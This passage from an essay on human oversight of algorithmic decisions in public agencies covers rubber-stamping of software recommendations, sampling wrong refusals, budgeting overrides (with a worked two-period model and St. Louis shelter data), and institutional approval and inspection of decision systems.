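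The main drawback is the time this takes. With 90 files in a seven-hour day, Anna has less than five minutes for each, which is rarely enough to form her own view. She could spend fifteen minutes on each of nine files chosen at random, enough to judge them properly, and still have about three and a half minutes for each of the others. That would give the agency a fair sample of her judgment, but most claimants would not benefit directly.

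If Anna has to explain herself only when she departs from a recommendation, agreeing is always less work. Albright's bail study, in which a recommendation changed decisions without adding any new facts, suggests that officials respond to differences like this. The agency could require officers to write a sentence for every refusal, whatever the software recommended, naming the claimant's excuse and explaining why it isn't enough. Some officers will paste in the same sentence each time. A supervisor can catch them by checking whether the reason given to Leila would fit every other letter in the pile. It is harder to catch an officer who has a language model write a different sentence for each file, and the supervisor may have to ask him about the case in person.

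None of this will help if Anna loses her job for disagreeing with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases that the system gets wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers when managers measure throughput. In practice, the agency would have to treat a wrong refusal made by following the software as seriously as a wrong payment made by overriding it. It would also have to look for wrong refusals, because many of the people affected will never complain.

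### Refusals that nobody contests

The agency can find some of these wrong refusals by fully checking a random sample. Suppose it refuses 1,000 late claims a year, 100 of them wrongly. A sample of 50 refusals would include about five mistakes, from which the agency could infer only that the true error rate is probably between 3% and 22%. A sample of 200 would narrow that range to roughly 6% to 15%.

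Sampling directly helps only the people whose files are sampled, and the others benefit only if the agency acts on what it finds. If three of the five had been in hospital, the agency can search the remaining refusals for hospital letters and add the missing entry to the menu. Sampling also can't settle questions of weight, such as whether thirteen days at home was too long.

An appeal can deal with questions of weight, but only for people who file one. The person who hears it must be able to substitute her own decision, because a reviewer who may only check that the program ran correctly will uphold the original decision on the ground that 41 is more than 30. She should also read the file before she sees the software's recommendation, for the same reason Anna should. If the same excuse keeps succeeding on appeal, somebody needs the power to change the rule, a power Sandra Palmen lacked.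 Appeals are slow, and Leila could lose her home before she wins hers, so the agency may have to pay her provisionally while she waits.

### Earning the power to override

If the agency checks overrides as well as refusals, it can learn which officers override soundly and reserve the power for them. This is tempting because a few bail judges outperformed the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues mention related findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. Most departures from the treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because doctors know more. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will be right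 for everyone, and they leave open how to constrain the least skilled.

Identifying the skilled officers requires checking many of their overrides. Suppose a good officer's overrides are right 60% of the time and a poor officer's 50%. If the agency checks 25 overrides by each officer and requires at least 15 to be correct, about a fifth of the poor officers will pass by luck. If it checks 100 and requires at least 60 to be correct, only about 3% of the poor officers will pass, but nearly half of the good officers will fail. An officer who overrides twice a week needs about a year to make 100 overrides.

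She has an incentive to override only when she is certain, so difficult claims may get less attention. The agency also can't score overrides on questions of weight. It would be safer to leave everyone with the power to override and ask officers with poor records to get a colleague's agreement first. Training might also help. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail.

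### One override and two chances to use it

Exceptions take up time, money and managers' patience, so an official can usually make only a limited number of them. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how she should use them. In its example, a caseworker places homeless households. In each of *T* periods, two households arrive and one place is available. The default policy gives the place to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other. The gain from overriding is how much more the other household would benefit from the place, or zero if it would not benefit more. The caseworker has *K* overrides for all *T* periods.

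She should override when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the most welfare she can expect with *n* periods and *k* overrides left. If *n* includes the current period, her threshold is

*V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1).

This is the difference that one more override would make to the remaining periods.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caseworker has one override to use over two periods. In each period, the gain from overriding is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she saves the override for the second period, she will use it on any gain at all, so saving it is worth ½ × 50 = 25 on average. She should therefore override in the first period only if the gain is at least 25.

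That happens with probability ½ × ¾ = 0.375, and gains between 25 and 100 average 62.5. Otherwise she waits and expects 25. Her expected total is

0.375 × 62.5 + 0.625 × 25 ≈ 39.1.

If she used the override at the first chance, however small the gain, she would expect a gain of ½ × 50 + ½ × 25 = 37.5. Being patient also leaves her with an unused override more often, 31% of the time compared with 25%, so a manager who finds one left over at the end of the year can't infer that she neglected anybody.

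If every gain doubles, so that gains run up to 200, a saved override is worth 50 and the caseworker raises her threshold from 25 to 50. The chance that a gain reaches the threshold is still 0.375. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same number leaves this chance unchanged for any number of periods and overrides, because the value of waiting is multiplied by that number too. Adding a fixed amount to every household's benefit also changes nothing, because it cancels out when the caseworker compares two households. An office that rarely overrides may therefore still be dealing with very serious cases.

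The override rate does depend on how the gains are distributed. Suppose a positive gain is 10 nine times out of ten and 410 the tenth time. The average is still 50 and the threshold 25, but the caseworker now overrides in the first period only 5% of the time, because she is waiting for the rare emergency. Waiting also raises her expected gain by more than before, to about 44.3, compared with 37.5 if she overrides at the first chance.

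### Shelter places in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed homeless households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no written default policy or set budget of overrides, so the researchers reconstructed a default by fitting a short decision tree to past placements, using 34 facts about each household. They counted the placements that differed from the tree's prediction, about 21% of the total, as overrides.

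Overrides shifted towards whichever kind of place had recently become free. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of withholding it from a household that the tree would have placed there. When about six more households than usual had left the shelters, those odds were 16% higher. This fits the model, in which a vacancy makes caseworkers more willing to override. It also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers could offer only what was available. The researchers fitted the tree without vacancy data, so a caseworker with no transitional place to offer would look the same as one saving an override. Pokharel and colleagues argue that availability isn't the whole explanation, because they compare households with the same recommendation, but they accept that the pattern doesn't separate their model from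 a general response to scarcity.

The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and higher in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in December. In the model, people use overrides early when waiting is unlikely to bring a much better opportunity. But Monday's cases may be harder, since households that waited over the weekend could arrive in a worse state. Pokharel and colleagues therefore call the calendar results descriptive. They also looked for evidence that caseworkers became more sensitive to the remaining places as the year went on, and found none.

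The two-period example doesn't show that agencies should give each officer a quota of overrides. There, a household with a gain of 20 is turned away in the first period, but would get the place in the second if the caseworker still had her override. Only the date differs, which was also Omar's complaint. When there aren't enough homes, some of this unfairness may be unavoidable. But Leila's agency can pay every valid claim, so a quota on exceptions would create a shortage where none exists, much as NaviHealth's 1% target did. It would probably also fetter the officers' discretion, because an officer with no overrides left couldn't consider the next excuse on its merits.

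In the example, timing also matters less than the number of overrides. A caseworker with one override can expect a gain of 37.5 if she uses it at the first chance, and careful timing adds only 1.6. Seeing both gains before choosing would raise the expected gain to about 41.7, while having a second override would raise it to 50.

The scarce resource at Leila's agency is officers' time. If Anna can make sixteen phone calls a day, she will do better to read all the day's letters before deciding whom to call, because then a claimant's chances won't depend on where her letter was in the pile.

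### Approval before adoption

An agency that wants to save money has little reason to do any of this. Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require the agency to justify both the software and the role it plans for people. The public or an elected body would then decide whether the agency may use the system.

The agency starts with a written report. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green cites scholars who include facial recognition and predictive policing among these. For everything else, the agency must assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software, given what is at stake. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the software can make most or all of the decisions, and too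 much human involvement may make them worse. In cases between these two, Green would leave decisions to people unless rigorous research shows that the software helps them.

An agency that wants people and software to work together needs evidence of how they perform together. Green suggests quick laboratory tests with members of the public, followed by tests with the officials who would use the system. The agency should keep monitoring the system after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities, because behaviour can change once the tests are over. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

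In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, an ECGI blog post from when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the law professor Talia Gillis gives another reason to test the algorithm and its user together. She and two colleagues showed in a mathematical model that removing a characteristic such as race from an algorithm can widen disparities if the person using it is biased. An agency that tested only the algorithm would miss this effect.

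The next step is public review. For cities, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department that wants to use surveillance technology must report on the technology's purpose and likely effects, and the city council discusses the report in public before approving or rejecting the plan. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for public comment, as they already do with new regulations. If the software later does harm, critics can ask the agency's leaders why they adopted it, and the leaders will find it harder to blame Anna.

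Green puts the burden of proof on the software and leaves people in charge by default. That default is too generous to offices whose staff are as inconsistent as the Miami asylum judges. Green notes that officials who decide alone should still face checks, and that an agency can reform itself without buying software. But a fair review would also require the agency to report how well its officers decide now.

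American lending provides some evidence about similar oversight. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated team for this work. Lenders had these teams mainly because regulators routinely inspect lenders, even when they don't suspect anything. The federal employment regulator, by contrast, mostly waits for somebody to complain.

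This suggests that a single approval before adoption won't be enough, and that someone from outside the agency should keep inspecting afterward. But the interviews don't show how much discrimination the inspections prevented, and Black and colleagues found that testing methods varied widely. They also report that the current US administration is dismantling parts of the oversight system, so this kind of protection depends on a government's willingness to maintain it.

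### The person who isn't in the report

Fair lending examiners look for discrimination against groups, so a lender could pass every inspection and still refuse one borrower because of a bankruptcy that never happened. Institutional oversight of public agencies has the same weakness, since it governs systems and may leave the individual exception unprotected. Suppose Leila's agency shows that its officers wrongly decide 120 of every 1,000 late claims without the software and 90 with it. The council reasonably approves the system, but that approval gives Leila nothing to rely on if her claim is one of the 90.

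*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system rather than the person affected. Green shifts attention from the professional to the institution, but still treats the claimant mainly as a member of the public who can comment beforehand. Before she fell ill, Leila had no reason to comment on software for late claims.

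Green could reply that his scheme would have protected her. Judging good cause takes discretion, so people would decide without software unless the agency had good evidence that it helped them. But the person deciding might be Carl, who refuses every late claim unread. Green's scheme also classifies whole types of decision, and only some late claims need discretion. If 950 of every 1,000 involve no excuse worth discussing, the agency can plausibly call the work routine and automate it, and the software will treat the other 50 claimants like everyone else.

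Reviewers could make up for part of this by testing how the system handles exceptions. Before approving it, the council could have the agency run a hundred invented claims through it, each with an excuse that no field on the form covers, and report how many reached an officer with the power to grant them. A high score would mean Leila had a better chance, but if her own claim didn't reach such an officer, she would still need a clause that covers her case and an appeal to someone who can apply it.
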